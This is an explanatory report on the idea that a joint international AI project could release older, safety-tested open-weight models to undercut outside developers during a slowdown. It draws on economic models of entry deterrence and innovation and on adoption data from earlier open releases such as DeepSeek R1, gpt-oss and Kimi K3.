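# Releasing older open models from a joint international AI project to displace outside developers

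## What is the strategy, and whom is it aimed at?

A joint AI project is a programme in which several governments pool money, chips and researchers to build advanced AI under shared oversight. Its supporters argue that a single well-funded developer with a clear lead could slow down when its models start to look dangerous, which a company with close rivals would find hard to do. No government has yet founded such a project. If one did, companies and states outside it could still train their own models and publish them for anyone to download. The project could respond by giving away its own older models once they have passed safety tests, so that outside developers lose the customers, investors and staff they need to keep up.

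### What a joint project would look like

Most versions of the idea are named after an existing institution. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes growing interest among academics and policymakers in an AI research coalition modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers to model the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications network. His design appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note with a draft treaty attached. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts.

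"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter because the world's chip industry depends on them. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it more likely that China will join later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

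Members would also agree that nobody in their countries could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run) without the project's approval. Even with approval, inspectors would check that the developer was not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research.

Members would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, so it could win most votes alone. The other founders would hold 15 per cent between them, another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep to the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to later members. A few major decisions, including when to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

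That rule bears directly on any plan to publish models regularly. The United States could block every release, because everyone else together holds only 48 per cent, but it could not force one through. The nine founders hold 67 per cent between them, a hair above the threshold, so without outside votes a single dissenting founder could sink a release. (Companies could buy shares but not vote them, which would shift these proportions somewhat.)

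### Open weights and the minimum pace

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Users of a closed model send requests to the owner's servers without seeing the weights, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. By this definition, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source.

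Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others can run on a personal device. Most of the capable ones now come from China, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot revoke them or update the copies, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly argued.

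Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This lag limits how long a joint project could safely stop. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a post in favour of a "CERN for AI", concedes that the number and competence of outside developers would set an upper limit on any slowdown.

A little arithmetic makes the limit plain. Suppose the project leads the best outside developer by L months and pauses for P months, while outsiders keep moving at a fraction r of their earlier pace. When the pause ends, the lead is

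L − rP.

If the project has a three-month lead and pauses for a year while outsiders continue at full speed, outsiders draw level after three months and finish the year nine months ahead. For the project to end the pause level with them, outsiders would have to slow to a quarter of their pace. The project could instead build a longer lead before pausing, which is the purpose of MacAskill's enormous training runs. Giving away older models is an attempt to lower r, the outsiders' pace.

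Outside developers might also slow down even if the project released nothing. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes a cycle in which Western companies create the frontier and part of that capability reaches builders through Chinese models. Outsiders who advance partly by copying the frontier would have less to copy if frontier development paused. The lag researchers measure while everyone is racing is therefore a poor guide to how fast outsiders would advance during a pause.

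### How the strategy would work, step by step

Displacement here means that an outside developer loses customers, funding or staff because a free model exists. The strategy is meant to cause this in five steps, each resting on an assumption that could fail.

1. The project publishes an older model that has passed its safety tests. This assumes that the members can agree on the release, that the tests catch dangerous abilities before a step nobody can undo, and that the older model still matches what outsiders offer. A project three months ahead of its rivals cannot displace them with a model that is a year old.

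2. Users adopt it. This assumes that they choose on price and quality. Amodei, in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. Governments do take up good foreign models on these terms: Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, as CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, has noted. But a ministry that distrusts Washington may hesitate over a model from a project in which the United States holds most of the votes.

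3. Outside developers lose revenue. This assumes that they live by selling access to models and that the free model can replace what they sell. A writer in the magazine Palladium explains why the loss could be severe. Research and training can take more than half of a major lab's spending on computing, and a firm that hosts somebody else's published weights skips that part of the bill. The article is a complaint about Chinese weights undercutting American companies. A joint project would be using the same mechanism on purpose.

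4. Investors and researchers leave. This assumes that investors care about profit and that departing researchers go somewhere harmless. A startup founder, bturtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, asks why anyone would spend billions on training when a better free model might appear tomorrow. Investors may well ask the same. Researchers are harder to predict, because a person who leaves a failing startup could join the joint project or a rival government's laboratory.

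5. Fewer strong models appear outside the project. This assumes that money and talent were holding outsiders back, and that the published weights do not help them more than the lost revenue hurts. An outside developer can fine-tune a published model (train it further for new skills) or distil it (train its own model on the published one's outputs). A group that could never have paid for the original training run then starts from its result.

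### Four kinds of outside developer

How much of this chain holds depends on how an outside developer pays for its models.

Some firms sell access to their own open models, and three Chinese startups, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, work roughly this way. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3 on its own servers while it prepared to publish the weights. An analyst in the article expected hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer the model too once the weights were out.

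The chain fits these companies best, and their finances were already shaky. In an April 2026 Interconnects essay, *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged that all three looked financially precarious given the growing cost of training. They do have some practice at surviving competition from freely available models, since other hosts can sell every Kimi model Moonshot publishes without having paid to train it. They can still sell the newest and best open model of the moment, but a good release from the joint project would remove that advantage.

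Conglomerates publish models to sell something else. Alibaba's executives argue that open Qwen models bring companies to its cloud business, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. A free model from the project would do little harm to either business, because someone would still have to rent servers or buy chips to run it.

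The conglomerates might still stop publishing, for a different reason. If Nvidia releases its Nemotron models so that customers have something good to run, the project's model would serve that purpose at no cost to Nvidia. But Alibaba would still have a reason to train its own models, because a model that runs equally well on every cloud wouldn't draw customers to Alibaba's.

State-backed national programmes are funded from public budgets, not sales, so a free model from the joint project would not take away their income. In Switzerland a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that owning the result is the whole idea of such efforts. A free model might still persuade a finance ministry that a weaker domestic model is a waste of money, and Singapore's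 choice of Qwen suggests that some governments are open to this reasoning. A government that wants independence from the joint project would conclude that its own model is worth funding.

Covert programmes are the hardest case. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a scenario in which the United States and China track down the world's AI chips and put them in data centres that both can inspect. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, which devised the scenario, estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government might use the remaining 1.5 per cent to train a secret military model, but the group calculates that such a programme would take more than a decade to reach a runaway cycle of AI improving itself.

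A programme of this sort has no customers or outside investors to lose, and published weights would save it work. The strategy can therefore only be aimed at developers that depend on customers or investors, chiefly the startups and, less directly, the conglomerates.

### Who has proposed what

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed, in a paper, treaty draft or policy brief, that a joint project release older models to displace outside developers. Several people have proposed parts of this strategy, usually for other reasons.

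On the institutional side, Brundage comes closest to this strategy. The last of the four steps in his plan is to distribute the project's technology around the world, and one of the methods he lists is open-sourcing weaker models. He calls this the strongest form of wide access, because nobody can reverse it, but also the one with the greatest risk of abuse. His motive is fairness, since he thinks everyone should share in the gains from advanced AI if everyone bears its risks. In the same post, he says that outsiders limit how long the project can slow down, but he does not suggest that open-sourcing weaker models might loosen that limit.

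When OpenAI released open models in August 2025, it argued in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that they would give "swing states" an incentive to build on democratic rather than autocratic AI. It expected adoption to reinforce itself, because each developer who improves a shared model makes it more useful to the others, as happened with the Linux operating system. OpenAI wanted governments to choose American suppliers, including itself, but did not claim that rival developers would run out of money.

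Security research also considers timed releases, in which a favoured group gets a model before the public does. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a policy that gives selected defenders early access to a model with dangerous uses and then publishes it for everyone. The head start has defensive value only if those defenders finish deploying their protections before the public release and before attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere. Up to a point, a longer delay helps by giving defenders more time. It only weakens a strategy of displacing outside developers, because customers have less reason to switch to an older model.

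Lambert describes nearly the opposite in his April 2026 essay. He expects the cost of training to discourage companies from publishing models near the frontier, leading the businesses that depend on such models to form a consortium and pay for shared ones. A member might contribute a tenth of the cost of training a frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough firms joined, and would get early access and some say over the design. Lambert admits that his instinct is to predict that any such consortium would fail, since training a good model takes a single focused team.

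If he is right about costs, strong open models from outside the project would become rarer even if the project published nothing, and the strategy would get credit for a decline already under way. His consortium would also be an awkward target, because its members would be paying to secure a supply of open models and would not need the model to earn money. They might welcome a free model from the joint project and cancel their contributions, or they might keep paying in case the project's members fail to agree on the next release.

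*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that Alexander describes, would weaken the profit motive in another way. Companies would keep training and selling models, under a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China raise together. Nearly all of their research, including algorithms and code, would become public almost at once, while the weights stayed inside guarded data centres. The planners reason that AI companies race for better algorithms because an algorithm that competitors lack is their main advantage. If every discovery reached all competitors immediately, it would give a company little advantage, and the company would have less reason to hurry. Critics reply that even a short lead would still be worth something.

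Under Plan A the methods are public and the weights are secret, whereas a project that released its older models would publish their weights and keep its methods secret. Either approach would help covert programmes. The planners accept that these programmes would get the published algorithms, and count on chip controls to keep them small. A published model would give covert programmes a finished product that they would not have to train themselves.

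## Does a free model make it unprofitable to train a rival one?

The strategy assumes that a company will stop training models if a free one takes away the money they would earn. Economists have studied similar questions since the 1970s in factories, airlines and coffee brands, and a few have recently modelled AI companies directly. Their findings are mixed. A free model takes customers from a rival, but it can also make the rival's next model cheaper to build. A rival that can no longer sell its current model may also have more reason to train a better one.

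### What a company can charge when a free model exists

In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor set out a simple model of this decision while asking whether open models speed up the race between AI companies. Taylor guessed that they do not. In the model, a single company trains closed models for profit, and its customers all value AI equally. Here x is the money spent on training a model, and f(x) is what a customer would pay per day to use it if there were no alternative.

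If the best free model cost x to train, customers already get f(x) for nothing. A company with a better model, which cost y, can charge only for the improvement. With n customers over m days, it earns

revenue = n × m × (f(y) − f(x)).

A better free model raises f(x), so the company earns less. But the company's decision is whether to train another model, z, and for that it needs to know how much extra revenue the upgrade would bring. It would earn n × m × (f(z) − f(x)) instead of n × m × (f(y) − f(x)). Subtract one from the other and f(x) cancels out:

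gain from upgrading = n × m × (f(z) − f(y)).

So a free model that is worse than the company's current one cuts the company's revenue but doesn't change how much it gains by upgrading. That gain shrinks only when the free model is better than the current one. The company then can't sell its current model, and the upgrade earns only its margin over the free model, n × m × (f(z) − f(x)).

### A worked example

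A hypothetical outside developer has 1 million customers. The best free model is worth $1.00 a day to each of them, and the developer's own model is worth $1.50. The developer could spend $100 million to train an upgrade worth $1.80 a day, which it expects to sell for a year.

The upgrade would let the developer raise its price from 50 to 80 cents a day, increasing its revenue over the year from $182.5 million to $292 million. The extra $109.5 million would cover the $100 million training cost and leave $9.5 million, so the developer goes ahead, and the joint project then publishes one of its older models.

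| Best free model | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Gain from upgrading | Training cost | Profit on the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (no release) | $182.5m | $292m | $109.5m | $100m | $9.5m |
| $1.40 | $36.5m | $146m | $109.5m | $100m | $9.5m |
| $1.60 | $0 | $73m | $73m | $100m | −$27m |
| $1.60, and the weights halve the training cost | $0 | $73m | $73m | $50m | $23m |

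A release worth $1.40 eliminates four-fifths of the developer's current revenue but does nothing to discourage the upgrade. Raising its value to $1.60 makes the upgrade unprofitable, so the developer stops. Any value above about $1.53 would be enough, because the upgrade is only just profitable to begin with.

The last row shows how a release could help the rival it was meant to displace. If the developer can build on the released weights and train its upgrade for half the price, it makes $23 million, more than it would have made with no release. The halved price is an assumption, chosen to show how a saving on training can outweigh a loss of revenue.

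Taylor's model leaves out the cost of keeping a company open, which matters a good deal in the $1.40 case. Suppose staff and offices cost $50 million a year. With no release, the developer upgrades and has $142 million left after all costs. After a $1.40 release, it loses $4 million if it upgrades and $13.5 million if it doesn't. Upgrading still loses less, but closing down would be better than either. A release can therefore drive a developer out of business without changing its incentive to upgrade, unless investors cover the losses in the hope of better years. The developer also has to come up with the $100 million before it sells anything, which is harder with $36.5 million coming in than with $182.5 million.

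Taylor also ignores the cost of running models because it tends to be small compared with revenue, but small differences in that cost can reverse the result. Suppose the $1.60 model costs a customer 20 cents a day to run, while the developer can run its own models for 10 cents. The free model is now worth only $1.40 net, so the developer can charge 40 cents for its upgrade and keep 30 cents after running costs. That comes to $109.5 million a year, which makes training profitable again. A project that wanted to displace outside developers would have to publish models that are cheap to run as well as good.

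Real customers also differ in what they need. Taylor suggests treating each specialised use of AI as a separate small monopoly, since a model that excels at programming may not excel at anything else. A general-purpose release would do little harm to a developer whose model is far ahead in one specialised use, and developers could respond to a good free model by specialising. That would still help the joint project if the specialties were harmless, but not if developers specialised in automating AI research.

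### Why rivals must expect more releases

The developer in the example decides today and sells for the next year, so it cares about future releases. In Taylor's model, the upgrade earns its full gain until the better free model arrives and the reduced gain afterwards. With a $1.60 release on the way, the total is $73 million plus $0.1 million for every day of delay, which stays below $100 million for any release in the first 270 days. A believable announcement could therefore stop the training run up to nine months before the project publishes anything.

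Economists call it entry deterrence when an established firm acts in advance to make a newcomer expect to lose money. The oldest version is limit pricing, in which the established firm keeps its price low to make the market look unattractive. But a newcomer's profits depend on prices after it enters, and the established firm can change its prices at any time. *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that if the newcomer is rational and knows everything the established firm knows, prices before entry have no effect on its decision.

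Low prices can affect whether a newcomer enters a market when the established firm knows something the newcomer doesn't, such as its own costs. The newcomer may take a low price as a sign that those costs are low. But it also knows the firm might want to give that impression, and Roberts and Milgrom found that entry could be less likely, equally likely or more likely than if the newcomer had known the costs.

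A joint project would be sending a similar signal. Outsiders who see a strong model described as a year old will infer that the project has a much stronger one in reserve. But they would have to discount the claim, because a struggling project would also have reason to publish its best model and call it old. Gedge, Roberts and Sweeting (2014) extend the theory in *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing*, because models with a single round of signalling are hard to test against data. In their model, which they apply to airlines, a monopolist has to signal year after year by pricing below the monopoly level.

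A firm can also deter entry by spending money it cannot get back. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms build factories larger than they need and threaten to flood the market if anyone enters. Avinash Dixit then asked whether a firm would really do so once a newcomer had arrived. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, Spence's result rested on a threat the firm would not have wanted to carry out. Dixit argued in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) that the firm's earlier decisions matter because they shape what the newcomer expects to happen after entry. A large factory deters newcomers if it makes high output the firm's best choice after they arrive.

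Published weights are a good commitment by this standard because the project can't take them back or start charging for them. But they age, and last year's release will not deter a developer planning next year's model. The stronger models that the project has trained but not yet published are its closest equivalent to spare factory capacity, since it can release one at almost no financial cost.

Releasing a stronger model may be very risky, though, which raises Dixit's question. Once an outside developer has spent its $100 million on training, the release can't undo that, so the members would be accepting the dangers of publication to punish a decision already made. An outside developer might reasonably bet that they would refuse, especially under MacAskill's two-thirds voting rule. A fixed release schedule, agreed in advance and hard to suspend, would be more convincing than a fresh vote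 each time, but it would also make it harder to hold back a model that turned out to be dangerous.

The more profitable a rival's plans are, the more firmly the project must convince it that a release is coming. In the worked example, a developer that sees a 26 per cent chance of an immediate $1.60 release expects to lose money on the upgrade. If training cost $80 million instead of $100 million, the project would have to convince the developer that the chance was above 80 per cent before it expected a loss.

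One release would also not deter a developer that looks further ahead. If the upgrade sells for two years, it earns $146 million against a $1.60 free model and is worth training. If the developer expects the project to publish a $1.75 model at the end of the first year, the expected total falls to about $91 million and the upgrade is no longer worth training.

Reputation can carry such expectations from one rival to the next. In a separate paper on predatory behaviour, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) discuss IBM's response to companies that sold equipment compatible with its computers, citing evidence that IBM feared a weak response would encourage more of them. They also suggest that price wars over coffee may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to take its Folger's brand into New York City. The joint project would face several outside developers at once, and each would watch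 what happened to the others. If the project skipped a release because its members were quarrelling, every outside developer would learn that such disputes can stop a release.

Keeping competitors out of a market is sometimes too expensive. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture covers accommodated entry, in which the established firm accepts that a competitor will arrive and invests to change how they compete. A joint project could do the same by publishing strong models for the uses it least wants outsiders to develop and leaving safer markets to them.

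### Experience keeps customers, openness lets them go

Customers may stay with a model they know even when a rival offers an equally good one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyzes this using three parties and two periods. An incumbent sells access to a general-purpose model. A deployer, such as a company building a coding assistant, adapts the model for its own users. In the second period, an entrant offers another model at a low fee. The paper assumes that the two models are about equally capable, so the deployer compares their fees and the cost of adapting each one.

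The more the deployer uses the incumbent's model, the better its engineers understand its strengths and failures, and the cheaper it becomes to adapt the same family again. Openness has two effects. Published weights, documentation and tools make the incumbent's model easier to adapt at once, but the deployer can reuse some of that material when it switches to the entrant. If both models cost the same in the second period, the deployer stays when

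k × Q ≥ η,

where Q is how much it used the incumbent's model in the first period, k is how much each unit of use teaches it, and η is how open the incumbent was.

Xu and colleagues find that a profit-seeking incumbent picks one of three strategies, depending on k, the strength of learning from experience. If experience counts for little, the incumbent opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave later (Harvest). If learning is somewhat stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to retain the deployer (Defend). If learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee to encourage use and can be more open, though not completely (Dominate).

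A joint project that published everything for free would combine the low price of Dominate with the full openness of Harvest. Xu and colleagues restrict their analysis to levels of learning at which full openness loses the deployer even if the incumbent matches the entrant's low fee. Charging nothing improves the project's chances somewhat. In one of their illustrations, a fully open incumbent that matched the entrant's fee in both periods would need k to reach about 0.27 to keep the deployer. Solving the same equations with a fee of zero in both periods gives about 0.16. A project that never needs revenue can therefore keep deployers who would leave a company.

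Openness can also attract competitors who would otherwise stay out. In an extension of the model, the entrant pays a fixed cost to enter the market. With the same illustrative numbers, an entrant that wins the deployer earns 2.8 units if the incumbent discloses nothing and 7.0 if it discloses everything. Entrants whose fixed costs lie between those figures would enter only because the incumbent was open. The entrant earns more because the deployer can adapt the entrant's model more cheaply. Any saving on the entrant's own training would add to this gain.

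Limit pricing works in this extension only because the incumbent posts a fee that it can't change. Otherwise, it would raise the fee as soon as the entrant gave up, and the entrant would know this. The joint project doesn't have this problem with models it has already published.

The project could also choose what to publish. Xu and colleagues find that an incumbent can be more open and still keep the deployer when its disclosures are hard to reuse with other models. That favours publishing weights while keeping training methods private. The incumbent has less room to be open when the deployer's own experience carries over to other models, because the deployer is then harder to keep. Companies that build their products to work with any model would be the first to go back to an outside developer with something better.

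*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. These preliminary estimates suggest that developers publish mostly for later benefits. Other developers adapt the model, the owner learns from what they do, and its next model improves and attracts more users. If the joint project attracted those users instead, an outside developer would lose most of its motive for publishing its weights, though it could still train models and keep them closed.

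### What opening does to a lead

Developers compete for a lead over their rivals as well as for revenue. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the Quebec AI institute Mila, leaves revenue out and defines each developer's payoff as its own scientific progress minus that of its best rival. A developer that opens its model gains because outsiders fix bugs, build extensions and apply for jobs. Its competitors also gain, since they can study the model and build on it. Opening the model raises the developer's payoff only if the developer gains more than its best rival does.

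Opening a model fully can shrink the project's lead even if the project gains more than its closest rival, because a more distant rival may gain enough to move into second place. Suppose the project stands at 10 on some scale of progress, one outside developer at 7 and another at 5. If opening fully adds 1.5 to the project's score, 1 to the nearer rival's and 4 to the more distant one's, the distant rival moves into second place at 9, and the project's lead falls from 3 to 2.5.

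Mladenovic and colleagues also let players open partially, for instance by publishing only the weights. If the project in this example released two-thirds as much, and the gains shrank in proportion, it would reach 11 and both rivals would stand at about 7.7, so its lead would grow to 3.3. More openness helps the project until the distant rival catches the nearer one, and harms it after that.

Their analysis suggests that developers far behind have the most reason to release their models openly, because the leaders learn little from those models while the developers gain a lot from the community's help. The joint project is meant to be the leader, so it has the least reason to publish its best work. Rivals would learn less from an older model, particularly those that have already matched it.

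This payoff leaves out displacement, but it is easy to add. Releasing older models to displace rivals is a bet that the rivals' gain is negative, meaning that an outside developer loses so much money and staff that it ends up further behind than if the project had published nothing. If so, a release is worthwhile even when the project itself gains nothing. But the condition must hold for the best rival. If a release ruined three startups but saved the best rival, a government laboratory, six months of work, the project's lead would shrink.

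### When competition makes rivals work harder

Lower earnings do not always discourage innovation. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), like Taylor, compares what a firm earns with an innovation to what it earns without it. Tougher competition can reduce earnings without the innovation by more than it reduces earnings with it, which raises the reward for innovating. The paper calls this the escape-competition effect and predicts it among firms at roughly the same technical level. A firm that has fallen behind earns little anyway, so competition mainly shrinks its reward for catching up.

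Combining the two effects, Aghion and colleagues predict that innovation first rises and then falls as competition grows. They tested this on 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by profit margins. The data followed the predicted curve, with its peak near the median level of competition. To check that competition was the cause, they used policy changes with little obvious link to innovation, including the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape.

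Taylor's model can never produce an escape-competition effect, because its customers pay for the size of the improvement. If they instead paid 50 cents a day for whichever model was best, however narrowly, and nothing for any other, the developer in the worked example would have no reason to spend $100 million on an upgrade, because it already has the best model. If the project then published its $1.60 model, the developer's current model would stop earning and the upgrade would win back $182.5 million a year, so the release would cause the training run it was supposed to prevent. To prevent the upgrade, the project would have to persuade the developer that something worth more than $1.80 would be free within 200 days, which is how long the upgrade needs to pay for itself.

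Critics of Taylor's model raised a similar possibility. A company that would rather not push the frontier as fast as it can may go slowly while its current model earns comfortable profits. A free model close behind cuts those profits, so the company speeds up, until free models become good enough to bankrupt it. Another objection is that founders of such companies tend to believe strongly that they will succeed, so bad news about profits may take a long time to change their plans. Taylor called the analysis simplified and listed several missing factors, including prestige, recruitment and uncertainty about future releases.

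Going by the British evidence, a free competitor would probably reduce innovation, because it pushes margins towards zero and innovation peaks before margins fall that far. But the data cover brewers, car makers and steel producers, whose customers cannot download the product and retrain it, as users of an open model can.

In a model by Aghion and colleagues, a lagging firm can catch up at some rate without doing any research, by imitating the leader. Suppose competition is fierce and the leader's profit is 0.5. Without imitation, the lagging firm does research, and so catches up, at a rate of 0.41. With an imitation rate of 1, its research rate falls to 0.06, but it catches up at a rate of 1.06, about two and a half times as fast. After a release, an outside developer could therefore cut its research budget to almost nothing and still close the gap sooner, and how long the project can safely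 pause depends on that gap.

### Which assumptions decide the sign

Lost revenue and cheaper training can go into one condition. Suppose a release is worth v a day, more than the outside developer's current model but less than its planned upgrade, and that the weights save the developer a share s of its training cost C. The release makes training less attractive only if

n × m × (v − f(y)) > s × C.

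For the $1.60 release in the worked example, the left side is $36.5 million. The release discourages the developer from training if it saves the developer less than 36.5 per cent of the $100 million bill, and stops the developer outright if it saves less than 27 per cent. If the release is no better than the developer's current model, the left side is zero and any saving makes training more attractive. The project would then rely entirely on the developer running out of cash.

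This condition assumes that customers pay for the size of the improvement. If they pay for having the best model, a release that overtakes the developer's current model encourages the developer to train a new one, and only the prospect of further releases discourages it. The condition also assumes that the developer trains models to make money, which is not true of a government that wants its own model.

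The effect also depends on how many customers a developer has. If the weights save developers no money, a release worth $1.60 changes the decision only for those with between about 910,000 and 1.37 million customers. Smaller developers could not have afforded the upgrade anyway, and larger ones still make a profit on it. A release worth $1.75 would stop developers with up to about 5.5 million customers, but it would have to be nearly as good as the model they were planning to train.

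## What happened to other developers after earlier open releases?

Three releases from 2025 and 2026 come closest to testing the strategy. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that belongs to a hedge fund group, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and sold access to it for a small fraction of American prices. OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept stronger ones for paying customers. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights. Only OpenAI was giving away models clearly weaker than its best, and none of the three developers had announced a plan to put competitors out of business.

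### Customers

Much of the public evidence on which models people use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. It counts traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, used these data to track the closed models of the American laboratories Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

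| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four laboratories | Everything else | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

Use of the closed models grew almost fortyfold in the eighteen months after R1, but their share fell because use of other models, mostly open ones, grew more than two hundredfold.

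Nearly all of that fall came in the first half of 2026. A year after R1, the four laboratories had lost only two points of market share. Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this is because nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese startup Zhipu, can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. "Nobody" is too strong, since DeepSeek's models handled a large part of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in 2025. But customers seem to have moved in large numbers only when open models could do the work they were paying for. To draw customers away from outside developers, a joint project's older models would have to be able to do that work too.

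The closed laboratories may have lost business even though use of their models grew. If they had kept 62 per cent of a market that grew just as fast, they would have processed about 36 trillion tokens in that July week instead of 13 trillion. They could not have captured all of the 23 trillion difference, because much of the new use exists only because open models are cheap. Their loss was therefore between zero and 23 trillion tokens, and the OpenRouter data can't narrow that range.

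OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its users can switch models easily, while large companies often buy directly from a laboratory or a cloud provider. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day according to Cloutier and colleagues, nearly five times as many as OpenRouter.

Price is the obvious reason to switch. At its launch R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. The gap has since narrowed at the top of the market. In September 2026 Mozilla reported that K3 scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores, at 30 per cent of the price. The saving per task was smaller because K3 uses more tokens to reach an answer. Running the whole index cost $2,437 with K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5, or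 57 per cent less.

Many customers pay more for closed models even when open ones perform nearly as well. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter traffic between May and September 2025, when open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance. Closed models still processed roughly 80 per cent of the tokens, at an average of $1.86 per million against $0.23 for open ones. Taboga argues that people buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. The service also includes the software that gives the model instructions and calls its tools, access to current information, fast servers, and a company to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Switching models also means rebuilding whatever a business has connected to the old one.

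In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Half used both, so most users of open models also used closed ones. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to bring an open model into production than a closed one. When asked about their difficulties, 27 per cent named the cost of computing, 26 per cent named security, privacy or compliance, and 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough.

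If the joint project only published weights, these difficulties would remain. Moonshot, for example, ran short of servers within days of launching K3 and stopped taking new subscriptions. To draw customers away from outside developers, the project would need cloud companies ready to host each model from the first day, with the support and guarantees that businesses expect.

### Llama and gpt-oss

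Open releases have done the most visible damage to other open models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Meta's Llama family fell from 37.4 per cent of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list. Mistral, the French company whose models once dominated the field, suffered a similar fall. European models' share of new adaptations fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in February 2026.

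Their customers could leave easily, because a company that runs downloaded weights on rented servers has no contract with the developer and can often replace one model with another that accepts the same requests. Lambert and Brand note that people who use open models tend to pick the best one available, so a slightly better model gets used much more. The joint project's release would therefore threaten other open models first, if it was better than they were.

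OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the best test of the joint project's approach because OpenAI was a leading laboratory releasing models weaker than its best, as the project would. Lambert and Brand compared downloads of similarly sized models at the same age. Six months after its release, the larger gpt-oss model had twenty times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model in its class. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million, while the runner-up, an older Mistral model, had 6.1 million.

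Chinese models still kept gaining after gpt-oss came out. They had overtaken American models in total downloads days earlier, in late July 2025, and the gap grew from 23 million downloads in August to 428 million the following March. By then, OpenAI's models had about 79 million downloads. Even if each had replaced a download of a Chinese model, gpt-oss would have narrowed the March gap by only 158 million, from a hypothetical 586 million. This is a generous upper limit, since some people must have downloaded gpt-oss in addition to a Chinese model, or in place of Llama.

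Download counts are noisy because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models, but other measures show a similar pattern. Chinese models had 72.7 per cent of open-model traffic on OpenRouter by January 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 0.7 per cent of scientific papers used gpt-oss. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use.

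One explanation is that the larger gpt-oss model never became the obvious choice for people who wanted the smartest open model. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* puts it slightly behind MiniMax M2, which came out less than three months later. Another is that OpenAI published only two sizes, neither small enough for a phone, while Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, according to Fortune (2026). gpt-oss did best among models of 100 to 250 billion parameters, where it had little competition and no other model had passed 7 million downloads.

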